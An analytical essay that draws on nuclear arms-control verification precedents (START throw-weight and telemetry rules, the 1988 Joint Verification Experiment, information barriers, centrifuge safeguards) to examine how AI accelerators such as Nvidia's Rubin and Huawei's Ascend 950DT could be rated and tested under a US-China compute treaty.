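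Heritage thought exhibitions were a poor substitute because they confirmed the declared dimensions of a mobile missile but not how many such missiles existed. It also cited American compliance reports on Russia's record under START. According to these reports, Russia had prevented inspectors from measuring the launch canisters of SS-24 missiles on trains, and some of its warhead covers were so large that inspectors could not count what was underneath. Russia had a similar grievance about the US Navy's covers and came close to making a formal complaint in 1995.

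One of Heritage's examples resembles under-declaring. Russia declared under START that its new Bulava missile carried at most six warheads, but the Russian press later reported ten. Press boasts are weak evidence, and these referred to especially light warheads that Russia may never have built. Still, inspectors could not have resolved the question by measuring the missile, because its length does not reveal how many warheads it can release.

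The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) defended the treaty two weeks later, noting that American inspectors now had 35 Russian sites to cover, down from about 70 under START. By that count, the annual quota rose from 0.4 inspections per site to about 0.5. Ten of the 18 yearly inspections also combined work that had previously taken two visits. Each missile, launcher and bomber now had its own identifying number, so inspectors could track individual weapons.

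The Union of Concerned Scientists also explained why New START needed less flight data. START counted every missile of a type as carrying the largest number of warheads that the type had carried in tests, so each side needed to watch the other's tests closely. Under New START, inspectors could visually check a sample of missiles.

This is the better argument on the limits that New START set. Heritage was right that the Americans would learn less about new Russian missiles, but most of the missing information was about features the treaty did not limit. Its worry about hidden mobile missiles was more serious, but exhibitions were never meant to deal with that.

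Like START, a chip agreement would count each item by the rating of its type, so the lighter checks in the 2010 New START treaty would be a poor model. The two states would need to measure what each type of chip can do, and measure it again when they had reason to doubt the result.

### What happened when the inspections stopped

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia announced it was temporarily withdrawing its sites from inspection. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though his government said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications.

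Exhibitions needed the same visits, and there is no public sign that either country held one after the pause. Melamed and Rusten had expected Russia to start deploying Sarmat, a new heavy missile, in 2022, and had treated the missile's inclusion under New START as a reason to extend the treaty. The United States and Russia extended it in 2021 for the full five years that the text allowed, but American inspectors had no chance to measure a Sarmat or any other new Russian missile in those years.

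New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the duty to exhibit new types ended with it. Either country could still invite the other to see a weapon, but neither could require the other to show one.

The results of earlier exhibitions remained useful because missile types change slowly enough for old measurements to cover much of an arsenal for years. The length of an RS-24 measured in 2011, for example, is still valid. Nvidia has been releasing a new generation of accelerators every year or two, so a pause as long as the one that began in 2020 would leave several generations unrated. Provisional ratings would have to fill the gap, and setting them high would give each owner a reason to resume the benchmarking sessions.

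One older arrangement was less vulnerable to the dispute. In 1988 the two countries had agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch. The text, which the State Department reproduces with the START documents, has no end date and does not depend on any other treaty. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep sending these notices. Negotiators could similarly put chip ratings and test sessions in a separate agreement, so that a dispute over data centre inspections would not automatically end them.

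## How rivals have measured each other's weapons without seeing the design

Missile exhibitions confirmed size and appearance, but a chip's rating is a claim about performance. Article II of START, in the US State Department's *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, did limit one kind of performance, the weight a missile could carry, and the two sides got their evidence from test flights.

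### Throw-weight

Many long-range missiles carry several warheads on a small final stage, which steers and releases them one at a time towards different targets. The US State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-Weight* defines the throw-weight of such a missile as the weight of that stage, its remaining fuel and everything on board when the first warhead or decoy is released. For a missile without such a stage, throw-weight is the weight of the payload alone.

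START capped the combined throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles at 3,600 tonnes from the seventh year after the treaty entered into force. Each missile type had its own throw-weight figure, which counted toward the cap once for every deployed missile of that type, much as a chip's rating would count once for every chip.

Throw-weight also set a minimum for the number of warheads counted for most new types. The minimum was 40 percent of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and a lightest warhead of 150 kilograms would count as carrying at least five warheads (800 / 150 = 5.3), even if its owner had only ever tested it with three. The rule did not automatically apply to missiles whose front section had a fundamentally new design, and the two governments would have had to agree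 on a rule for those in their joint commission.

An owner that wanted a low figure could have flown the missile with a light load. The protocol prevented this by requiring the owner to calculate the heaviest load the missile could carry over a standard distance, 11,000 kilometres for a land-based missile and 9,500 for a submarine missile. At least one test flight had to carry that much. The owner used its own methods for the calculation, but it had to assume that the missile started with full tanks and burned almost all its fuel, so it could not lower the figure by assuming that the engines shut down early.

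The first seven flights of a new type normally did not count, presumably because early flights are experiments. But an early flight did count if its load exceeded that of every later flight by more than 20 percent or 250 kilograms, whichever was less, so a side gained little by testing heavy loads early and light ones afterwards. Each side also had to announce two of the later flights in advance, which gave the other time to position its ships, aircraft and radars.

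The throw-weight rules are the closest precedent for a chip rating. A missile's rating was the best performance its owner had shown, but no lower than a calculated minimum. The standard distance served the same purpose that a standard set of computing tasks would serve for chips. An owner could not raise the throw-weight of an existing type by more than 21 percent, and chip makers would need a similar limit, because better software often makes a chip faster after its release. When the two sides disagreed about a figure, the owner's number stood until they resolved the dispute. That rule would be a mistake for chips, since an owner that had under-declared would benefit for as long as the dispute lasted.

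### What the tapes had to contain

During a test flight, a missile radios readings from its sensors, called telemetry, to the ground. Article X of START required each side to broadcast all the measurements taken on board, and it banned encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams and capsules that store the readings for later recovery. The testing side also had to hand over tapes of the broadcast after every flight, and a later amendment gave it 65 days.

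Such a tape is a long stream of numbers, so the US State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* also required the testing side to explain how the stream was organised. That side had to name the parameters that showed how fast the missile accelerated, when its stages separated or when it released warheads, and say how to convert them into physical units. It could leave the other parameters unnamed, and it chose which measurements to take.

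The testing side also had to supply a record of the missile's acceleration, with at least five readings a second, accurate to 0.1 metres per second squared. The other side could use this record to calculate the weight of the missile's load, because a rocket accelerates faster as it burns fuel and becomes lighter. Suppose a stage's engine pushes with constant force and, after a correction for gravity, acceleration rises from 20 to 60 metres per second squared. The missile then weighs a third of what it did at ignition. If the stage held 4,000 kilograms of fuel, the missile weighed 6,000 kilograms before the burn and 2,000 after it. Subtracting the weight of the empty stage gives the weight of the load. An error of 0.1 metres per second squared in the first reading would change the 2,000-kilogram figure by only about 15 kilograms.

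Analysts doing this calculation need to know how much fuel the stage held, which they can estimate from its size. The lengths and diameters that inspectors confirmed at exhibitions therefore also helped analysts judge performance.

Both sides could still hide some data about warheads. They could record some measurements in a capsule or encrypt them on up to 11 test flights a year. Capsules were mainly for the minutes when hot gas around a falling warhead blocks its radio. Encryption was mostly for retired types of missile, and only for data on the front section after it had separated. Neither side could encrypt data about the engines or the stage that released the warheads.

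Each government needed the other's equipment to read the telemetry tapes it received. Both had to demonstrate their playback machines within 120 days of signing the treaty, and the US State Department's *Annex 1 to the Telemetry Protocol* required each to supply the machines to the other. A government that received a poor tape could complain, and the other then had 45 days to explain or send a new copy. Under the rules in the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, the receiving government could not publish the data.

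A chip could produce a similar record of its own speed and temperature during a test, and the maker could agree to explain only the readings that affect the rating. A missile's sensors also belonged to its owner, but it flew through open sky, where a rival could check their readings against its own radar. A chip runs in a closed room, so visitors would need to bring their own instruments.

### The joint nuclear tests of 1988

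In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they were keeping to the limit, but neither ratified the treaty for 16 years, partly because they long disagreed about how to measure each other's explosions.

The Soviet government favoured the seismic method, which uses distant stations to record how strongly an explosion shakes the ground. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the conversion as

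M = A + B log q + correction,

where M is the strength of the shaking, q is the yield (the power of the explosion) in kilotons, and A and B come from past explosions of known size. The correction is necessary because hot rock deep under Nevada weakens the waves, while the rock under the Soviet test sites carries them well. In 1965 the Americans set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, where the rock also carries waves well, and the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons.

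In 1977 an American scientific panel accepted that estimates of the size of Soviet explosions needed a correction, but it recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating them. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on tests, and van der Vink and Paine attribute these accusations to the panel's choice. Neither was a neutral observer, since van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that was running its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union. A 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment supports their view, finding that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit.

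The Reagan administration preferred an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how quickly the cable gets shorter. A faster shock wave means a bigger explosion. The administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within about 30 percent at Soviet sites for explosions above 50 kilotons, compared with a factor of two for distant seismic stations. But the prediction assumed kinds of rock in which Americans had already tested. An error of one metre in the distance to the bomb would also change the estimate by about 50 kilotons for an explosion near the limit.

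Even with an uncertainty factor of two, a state could not safely test at 300 kilotons, because fewer than one in 40 such tests would have registered at 150 or below. Combining independent measurements narrows the range. If each of n methods has an uncertainty factor of two, the combined factor is 2 raised to the power 1/√n, which is about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. The same arithmetic would apply to a chip timed on several unrelated tasks if the errors were random, but a maker that had tampered with the chip could push all the results in the same direction.

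In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try the methods side by side in a Joint Verification Experiment. By January the Soviet flag was flying at the Nevada Test Site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Soviet technicians began work there in April, and the foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement on 30 May. The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August, about eight months after the decision, and the second was on 14 September at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

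The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* describes the Nevada site on the eve of a nuclear test that Soviet scientists would measure. The agreement ran to 105 pages, the test cost $25 million, and 45 Soviet staff were working at the site. Americans needed an invitation to enter the Soviet trailer camp. A fence with signs authorising deadly force protected the cables between the Soviet instruments and the bomb. At Semipalatinsk, the Americans drilled their own hole with their own rig, and the equipment arrived on US military transport planes.

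The rules also allowed each host to search the visitors' belongings. In July, Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates that an American official and two contractors had packed. The State Department called it a misunderstanding, but the three men did not go back. Even a tiny sample can be valuable, and a visiting chip engineer could take out data at least as valuable on a memory stick.

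The explosions were useful only because the two sides had first exchanged information they had kept secret. In June each gave the other the yields and locations of five past tests, along with geological data. The Americans had never seen Soviet yields before. Each side also received rock samples from the other's test site. With these, each could calibrate its seismic formula for that site, and neither had to explain how its bombs worked.

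Each side measured both explosions with its own on-site equipment, according to *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* (1988), a talk given during Washington's debate over the treaty that autumn. Seismic stations also recorded them. The American cables measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, according to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine. The Soviet news agency TASS said that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, as planned, and pointed out that the method Washington was promoting had put the American explosion over the limit. American officials replied that the explosion was clearly below it.

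The two results differed by 11 to 16 percent. That is within the 30 percent claimed for the cables, so the test discredited neither method. It also showed that two competent teams can measure the same event and get results on opposite sides of a legal limit. Negotiators on chips would have to decide beforehand how large a gap between the two teams' results they will accept, and which result becomes the rating when the gap is within that limit. Outsiders could not take the comparison much further because the US government refused to release the yield data, although Soviet officials had reportedly agreed to publication. A lawsuit to obtain the data failed.

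### What followed for the test-ban treaty

The experiment produced procedures that both sides agreed to in the 1990 protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974). The protocol gave each side the right to use both the on-site cables and the seismic method on any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and to send inspectors to collect data on the site for tests above 35 kilotons. During the first five years, if the other side held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in a year, the visitors could use their cables at two of its largest tests instead. This kept the teams in practice and gave them new data for their formulas.

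The cables could not properly measure some explosions, for instance because the bomb's container or the tunnel had an unusual shape. The rival could then demand a reference test, an explosion with a standard layout that the cables could measure. Seismic stations would record both explosions, and the known yield of the reference test would help calibrate the estimate for the other. Similarly, if an accelerator's design makes it run ordinary test programs badly, the two teams could compare it with a chip they had already rated.

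The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The last Soviet test had taken place on 24 October, so American teams never used the new procedures on a Soviet explosion.

People disagree about how much the experiment achieved. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits it with bringing about ratification. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought its main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations used the dispute over cables to delay a complete ban on testing, which cables could not have verified because they need a hole drilled beside a bomb at a known location.

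Their criticism applies more to motive than to measurement. The White House said openly that the United States hoped the experiment would persuade the Soviet Union to accept CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). Each government came to Nevada with a preferred instrument. In a chip session, one side might likewise press for a test program on which its rival's chips score high and its own chips score low.

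*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (amodo, 2026) cites the Joint Verification Experiment as an inspiration. amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in the idea. Its examples of claims to verify concern what chips are doing, such as whether they are training a model or only running one, and do not include how fast a chip is.

### Measuring a warhead through its launch tube

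On 5 July 1989, off the Black Sea port of Yalta, the Soviet navy let American scientists examine a cruise missile aboard the cruiser Slava. The NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences had arranged the visit. At the time, the two governments were arguing over whether anyone could tell a nuclear cruise missile on a ship from a conventional one.

The missile stayed in its launch tube, and the visitors already knew it carried a nuclear warhead. The Americans placed a germanium detector on the tube, which measures gamma-ray energies precisely enough to identify the material that emitted them. They found uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Soviet scientists tried their own equipment, including neutron detectors on a helicopter that detected the warhead from tens of metres away.

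The experiment showed that instruments could detect an unshielded warhead without anyone opening the tube. Nobody tried to hide the warhead, so the experiment did not show that the instruments would detect one shielded with lead. The germanium detector also recorded the relative strength of the gamma rays, which a physicist can use to estimate two things a weapon designer wants to keep secret, the grade of the plutonium and how much material surrounds it.

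An information barrier is meant to let inspectors check a weapon without seeing its design. A detector and a small computer sit inside a sealed box, the computer compares the reading with an agreed standard, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light. Britain and Norway began working on such a box in 2007 and tested it in June 2009, when they rehearsed dismantling a nuclear weapon. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire them. They therefore swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear state and Britain the inspector. The box had to identify radioactive cobalt, which stood in for the plutonium.

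The rehearsal showed that two states could design a box together and agree on how to use it, but trusting the box is harder. The host worries that the box may store or transmit the full reading, so it will want to keep the box after it has been near a warhead. The inspector worries that the host has rigged the box to show green every time, and cannot take it away afterwards to check.

A common remedy is to build many identical boxes and let the inspector pick one at random for the measurement and others to take home unused. Suppose there are ten, and the inspector uses one and takes apart another. The host cheats undetected only if the inspector uses a rigged box and dismantles a good one. Its best chance of this is about 28 percent (5/10 × 5/9), if it rigs five boxes. If the inspector dismantles two, the host's best chance falls to 17.5 percent, if it rigs three. These figures assume that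 taking a box apart always reveals the tampering, which is optimistic for a modern processor with billions of transistors, so some designers prefer old or very simple electronics.

An information barrier could show whether a chip's speed exceeds an agreed number while hiding the detailed measurements. The result would apply to the chips in the data centres only if they were the same as the chip tested.

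### Inspectors in the enrichment halls

Private companies have secrets to protect as well. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the kind of uranium needed for reactors and bombs from the rest. Plants link thousands of them in groups called cascades. A plant that makes fuel for power stations could also make weapons material if its operator rearranged the pipes or ran the uranium through again, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material, wanted its inspectors to enter the cascade halls.

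Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, had good reason not to want outsiders studying its centrifuges. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

From 1980 to 1983, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, the countries with centrifuge technology, including the United States, Japan and Australia, worked out a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency. Inspectors could make a limited number of visits to a cascade hall each year, four to twelve for a medium-sized plant, and the operator had to let them in within two hours. They walked an agreed route, looked for changes to the pipework, and could measure the enrichment of the uranium at agreed points. Outside the hall, they weighed and sampled the uranium that entered and left the plant.

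The centrifuges' casings hid the rotors, whose material, length and speed remained secret. Two hours' notice gave the operator time to cover sensitive equipment but not enough to rebuild a cascade that was making weapons material. In the 1990s the IAEA added a stronger check, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and send the cloth to a laboratory. A few particles of highly enriched uranium can reveal what a plant has been making, even if the operator has since cleaned up.

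Inspectors in these halls could check what a plant produced without learning how well a single centrifuge worked, so the arrangement offers little help with rating a chip. It is better evidence on whether companies will admit foreign inspectors. Urenco did, after about three years of negotiation, under rules that fixed where inspectors could walk and how long the operator had to prepare. But the British and Dutch governments controlled much of Urenco through companies they owned and could largely tell it what to do, while Washington has less control over Nvidia.

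## What tests can establish about an accelerator

Unlike Urenco's centrifuges, which were never on sale, most accelerators can be bought, and independent engineers regularly publish measurements of them. Their papers, the makers' data sheets and the American export rules show which properties of a chip a joint test session could confirm and which it could only estimate.

### How TPP works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, adopted total processing performance (TPP) in 2023 to replace a measure called "bits x TOPS". Companies had told the office that the old calculation was unclear, and one complained that it turned on the word "operations", according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS (2025) gives the formula as

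TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, is the basic step of AI arithmetic. The formula has a 2 in it because chip makers count this step as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest number going into the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs add up, and if it handles several number formats, the highest TPP counts. A chip that does 150 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is enough on its own to bring it under the strictest American controls.

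The factor of 2 counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. A maker that counted it as one would halve its chip's rating without stating anything false, so a treaty would have to specify which count to use.

In 2006 the US government dropped an earlier formula for rating computers because arithmetic on short numbers inflated the results, as Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains. The replacement relied on 64-bit arithmetic, so it would be a poor measure of AI chips, which do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. TPP is a compromise that weights each operation by the length of the numbers, so a chip that does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP in both formats.

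BIS assumes that a chip's peak performance is the highest figure its maker claims in a manual or brochure. This works for export controls, but two sides that agreed to cap computing power would have to test the claim.

### One Nvidia chip and one Huawei chip

Nvidia's newest accelerator is the Rubin GPU, which it sells in racks of 72, though it lists the speed of a single chip in each format. Huawei's closest equivalent is the Ascend 950DT, and Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD* gives figures for a cabinet of 64. The table shows the cabinet figures divided by 64 and the TPP calculated for both chips. Speeds are in trillions of operations a second.

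| Number format | Rubin speed | Rubin TPP | 950DT speed | 950DT TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 4,000 | 64,000 | 486 | 7,775 |
| 8-bit | 17,500 | 140,000 | 919 | 7,350 |
| 4-bit | 35,000 | 140,000 | 1,783 | 7,131 |

If each chip is rated in the number format that gives it the highest value, Rubin's rating is 140,000 and the 950DT's is 7,775. These ratings equal about 8.8 and 0.49 H100-equivalents, the unit in the model treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares, so one Rubin would count as much as 18 of the Huawei chips. If the two governments agreed to count only 16-bit arithmetic, one Rubin would count as much as eight of them. The ratio changes because Nvidia has devoted far more of Rubin's circuitry to short numbers, while the 950DT's speed roughly doubles each time the numbers halve in length. Chinese negotiators would therefore want each chip's highest rating to count, and American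 negotiators would want the 16-bit rating.

Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for Rubin, which would make the TPP 200,000. A footnote marks this as a sparse figure, which assumes that many of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. Lockwood points out in *peak FLOPS* that the chip does not really do more arithmetic in this mode. BIS counts only dense figures, which assume no zeros. Competitors make the same correction. AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC*, for example, halves one of Nvidia's published H200 figures before comparing it with AMD's own chip.

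The other properties give smaller gaps. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory against 96 for Huawei's 950DT, and its memory can move 19.2 trillion bytes a second against 4.0 trillion. Its links to neighbouring chips carry 3 trillion bytes a second against 1.68 trillion. By these measures, Rubin is equivalent to 3, 4.8 and 1.8 Huawei chips. Each ratio is defensible for a different purpose, but the rating can use only one unless the treaty counts several properties separately.

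Makers also revise their own figures. Lockwood records an early plan for 13 trillion bytes a second of memory bandwidth on Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave 22 trillion at the chip's launch in January 2026, and the figure is now 19.2 trillion. The link speed has fallen from the 3.6 trillion bytes a second in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. The arithmetic speeds did not change. A state that declared the chip from its launch announcement would have reported planned figures, though there is nothing sinister in the changes.

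Huawei's figures vary more. In 2025 Huawei promised that the 950 series would do 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which makes a TPP of 8,000. The 950DT works out at 1,783 trillion. The 950PR, which uses the same die (the piece of silicon that does the computing), does 1,560 trillion on the Atlas 350 card, for a TPP of 6,240, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. A lower clock speed or some disabled cores could explain the gap between the two chips. The memory figures also differ. Huawei gives the 950DT 96 gigabytes, while Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, gives it 144.

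### What a tester can see, time or cut open

Some properties of a chip are visible, some appear only when it runs, and a few require someone to take it apart.

| Property | How a tester could establish it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size, markings, connectors, number of memory stacks | Look, photograph, X-ray | Chips of different speeds can look the same |
| Memory capacity | Fill the memory with random numbers and read them back | The maker can reserve part of it |
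| Memory bandwidth | Time the copying of very large blocks | Depends on the program |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth | Link two or more chips and time transfers | Needs the maker's cables and switches |
| Peak speed | Time large matrix multiplications in every format | Gives a minimum, not a maximum |
| Power | Put a meter on the supply during a test | Changes with the power setting |
| Die area and manufacturing process | Remove the cooler or lid, then cut into the die | Destroys the chip |

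Peak speed matters most for a rating, but it is the hardest to establish, because a better program or a higher power setting might always beat the measured time.

One way round this is to measure the parts of the peak separately. A chip's peak speed is the number of cores, times the operations each core does per clock cycle, times the clock speed. The matrix unit in an Ascend core does 8,192 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the Ascend 910B with 20 cores and a peak of 294.9 trillion operations a second, which matches 20 × 8,192 × 1.8 billion cycles a second. A tester could check each factor with a small program that fits inside a core and never waits for memory. To find the clock speed, the tester can use an outside clock to time a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

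The result still depends on which clock speed is used. Lockwood describes how companies calculated the peak performance of supercomputers built with Nvidia's A100. The chip can run at up to 1,410 megahertz, but Nvidia used 1,305, the speed the chip could sustain at its power limit on a standard test, and the supercomputer maker HPE/Cray used the base speed of 1,095. At full speed an A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has a TPP of 4,992, just over the 4,800 threshold. Its TPP would be about 4,620 at 1,305 megahertz and about 3,880 at 1,095, both under the threshold. BIS avoids the problem by asking for the theoretical maximum, and a treaty could copy that, but only the maker knows how fast the chip could safely run.

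Opening the chip also lets testers measure the area of its computing dies. BIS divides TPP by this area to get the performance density. An H100's die is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.5. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the strictest controls if its density is 5.92 or more, which stops makers from avoiding the limit by selling many small, fast chips.

Die area can also give a rough upper limit on a chip's transistor count or speed. Since 2025, American rules have told chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless they can show otherwise. A factory may estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the densest packing its process allows. This may greatly overestimate the true count, but if the estimate is below the limit, the true count is too. Testers could do the same with speed. If the best known design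 on a given process achieves 20 points of TPP per square millimetre, an 800-square-millimetre die probably cannot exceed 16,000. A maker that declared 15,000 therefore probably couldn't be understating the figure by much. If it declared 7,000, it would need to explain the gap, though an honest maker with an inefficient design would show the same gap.

### Why chips run below their peak

An accelerator reaches its peak only when data arrive fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Engineers describe this with the roofline model:

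speed = the smaller of C and I × B,

where C is the chip's peak speed, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the program does for each byte it fetches. *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026) works through an imaginary chip with a peak of 10 trillion operations a second and a memory that supplies 2 trillion bytes a second. A task that does two operations per byte can run at no more than 4 trillion. With 20 operations per byte the memory could feed 40 trillion, so the task runs into the peak instead. The crossover comes at five operations per byte.

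Links between chips can limit speed even further. In the same example, a task does 2 trillion operations but must also send 1 trillion bytes to other chips, over links that carry half a trillion bytes a second. The arithmetic would take 0.2 seconds, but the transfer takes 2 seconds, so the task runs at about 1 trillion operations a second, a tenth of the peak.

Real chips have much higher crossovers. For 16-bit numbers, *SGEMM-cube* (2025) puts them at about 153 operations per byte for Nvidia's A100, 213 for Huawei's older Ascend 910A and 295 for the H100. The makers' figures give about 208 for Rubin and 121 for the 950DT. A program that does 100 operations per byte is below both, so memory bandwidth would limit it to 1,920 trillion operations a second on Rubin and 400 trillion on the 950DT. At those limits, Rubin would be 4.8 times as fast, which is the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths,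 and its extra arithmetic units would sit idle.

A test designer can avoid the memory limit by choosing large matrices. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations and moves three matrices of n² two-byte numbers, so the program does n/3 operations per byte. On an H100, memory stops being the limit at about 900 rows.

Even software tuned to a chip can fall short of the chip's peak speed. *The Tensor-Core Beamformer* (2025) describes a signal-processing library that tunes itself to each GPU it runs on. With tables of 8,192 rows, the library reached between 50 and 85 percent of the GPUs' peak matrix speed. With small tables, it ran close to the limit set by memory. The library's developers reported these figures themselves, but they had good reason to make it fast and none to protect any one chip's reputation.

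This range makes a false declaration hard to detect in a joint session. Suppose a chip's true peak is 1,000 and the best test program reaches 700. If the maker declares 800, the chip appears to run at 88 percent of its peak, which looks like good engineering. A large matrix test alone would catch only a maker that lied by a wide margin, so the testers would also need the small programs that count operations per cycle.

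Some programs never come near an accelerator's peak speed because they make little use of the units that reach it. An Ascend core has a matrix unit for matrix multiplication and separate vector units for most other arithmetic. Xue and colleagues list 294.9 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the matrix units of a 910B and 9.2 trillion 32-bit operations a second for its vector units. A program made up mainly of additions and comparisons runs on the slower vector units. The gap between two chips can also depend on the type of operation. *AscendFHE* (2026), a paper on computing on encrypted data, compares an Ascend 910B3 with a version of the H100. The H100 has 2.6 times the peak on 16-bit matrix work and 5.6 times the peak on 32-bit integer addition.

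Heat and power also affect the result, because a chip lowers its clock when it gets too hot or reaches its power limit. Power rises roughly with the cube of the clock speed, since a faster clock also needs a higher voltage. A maker could therefore cap a sample at half its power and lose only about a fifth of its speed (0.8³ = 0.51). A reported speed should include the power at which the chip reached it, as when Dongarra (2026) gives a new supercomputer processor's peak as 60.3 trillion 64-bit operations a second at 690 watts. Cooling would also have to be part of the test conditions. Huawei's 950DT cabinet draws about 100 kilowatts and uses liquid cooling, so Huawei could reasonably reject a result from a bare chip on a bench with a fan.

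Makers' claims about whole systems are even harder to check. Nvidia claims that Rubin trains models up to 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell, the previous generation, and runs them up to five times as fast. The commentator chuanli11 (2026), analyzing the specifications in *Vera Rubin NVL72*, expects a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times for most programs without special tuning. The commentator labels this guess a hypothesis, but the reasoning follows the roofline model. Most of Nvidia's gain is in low-precision arithmetic, and the links between chips only doubled in speed.

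### What outside measurements of Ascend chips show

Independent papers on Huawei's chips are now common, but they give different figures even for peak performance. *AscendFHE* and *AscSpMM* (2026) both used an Ascend 910B3. *AscendFHE* puts its 16-bit peak at 295 trillion operations a second, and *AscSpMM* puts it at 313 trillion. The resulting TPPs are 4,720 and 5,008, on opposite sides of the 4,800 line. Both papers took the peak from documents and did not measure it. If the chip has 20 cores, the lower figure fits a clock speed of 1.8 gigahertz and the higher one about 1.9, so the difference may come from the clock speed each paper used.

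*Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) used a chip identified only as the 910B, with 24 cores and a peak of 376 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 6,016. In the list by Xue and colleagues, the 910B has 20 cores. Huawei evidently sells several chips under one name, and Nvidia does too. The H100 in *AscendFHE* is a plug-in card with a peak of 756 trillion operations per second, about a quarter below the 990 trillion of the H100 that serves as the unit in the model treaty. A rating would therefore have to apply to an exact model number. AMD (2026) already publishes a separate export rating for each model of its server processors, but disclaims liability if anyone relies on them.

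Most of these researchers worked at Chinese institutions or on Chinese machines and did not need Huawei's permission to publish, but they still depended on Huawei. *AscSpMM* and *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* both took their measurements with msprof, a profiling tool that comes with Huawei's software. That is fine for comparing two programs on the same chip, but testers who distrusted the chip's maker would want a timing tool from another source.

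*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes a Shenzhen researcher's attempt to run two large AI models on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. The software needed 12 patches to run properly, and Yu had to switch off two performance features that clashed with one of the models. Under heavy load, faults in the chips' cores occasionally crashed the program. Another bug silently corrupted the output while the program kept running.

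Yu's study is one researcher's field report, not a controlled benchmark, and it covers one generation of software. It still suggests that testers in a session have to check a chip's answers as well as its speed, because a fast chip can give wrong answers. It also suggests that a slow result is weak evidence of cheating when honest users of the same hardware have to give up speed to get correct results.

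Papers connected with the maker need to be read differently. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the processor in Huawei's large system as two dies in one package, with 24 matrix cores each. Xue and colleagues list 25 cores per die for the 910C, which has a similar peak performance. Anyone with the chip could find the right count in an afternoon by starting a program on every core, and that matters more than which count is right.

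### What software does to a rating after launch

Rewriting a program can make it run much faster on the same chip. *AscendGYM* (2026) measures this speedup on an Ascend 910C. Each test starts from a working kernel, a small program that does one operation on the chip, and counts only rewritten versions that still give correct answers. The best rewrite of one kernel ran about 3.29 times as fast as the original, while the best rewrite of another ran only 1.17 times as fast.

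If START's 21 percent limit on growth in throw-weight were applied to these gains, the second kernel's would be within the limit, but the first kernel's would make the chip count as a new type, even though its hardware had not changed.

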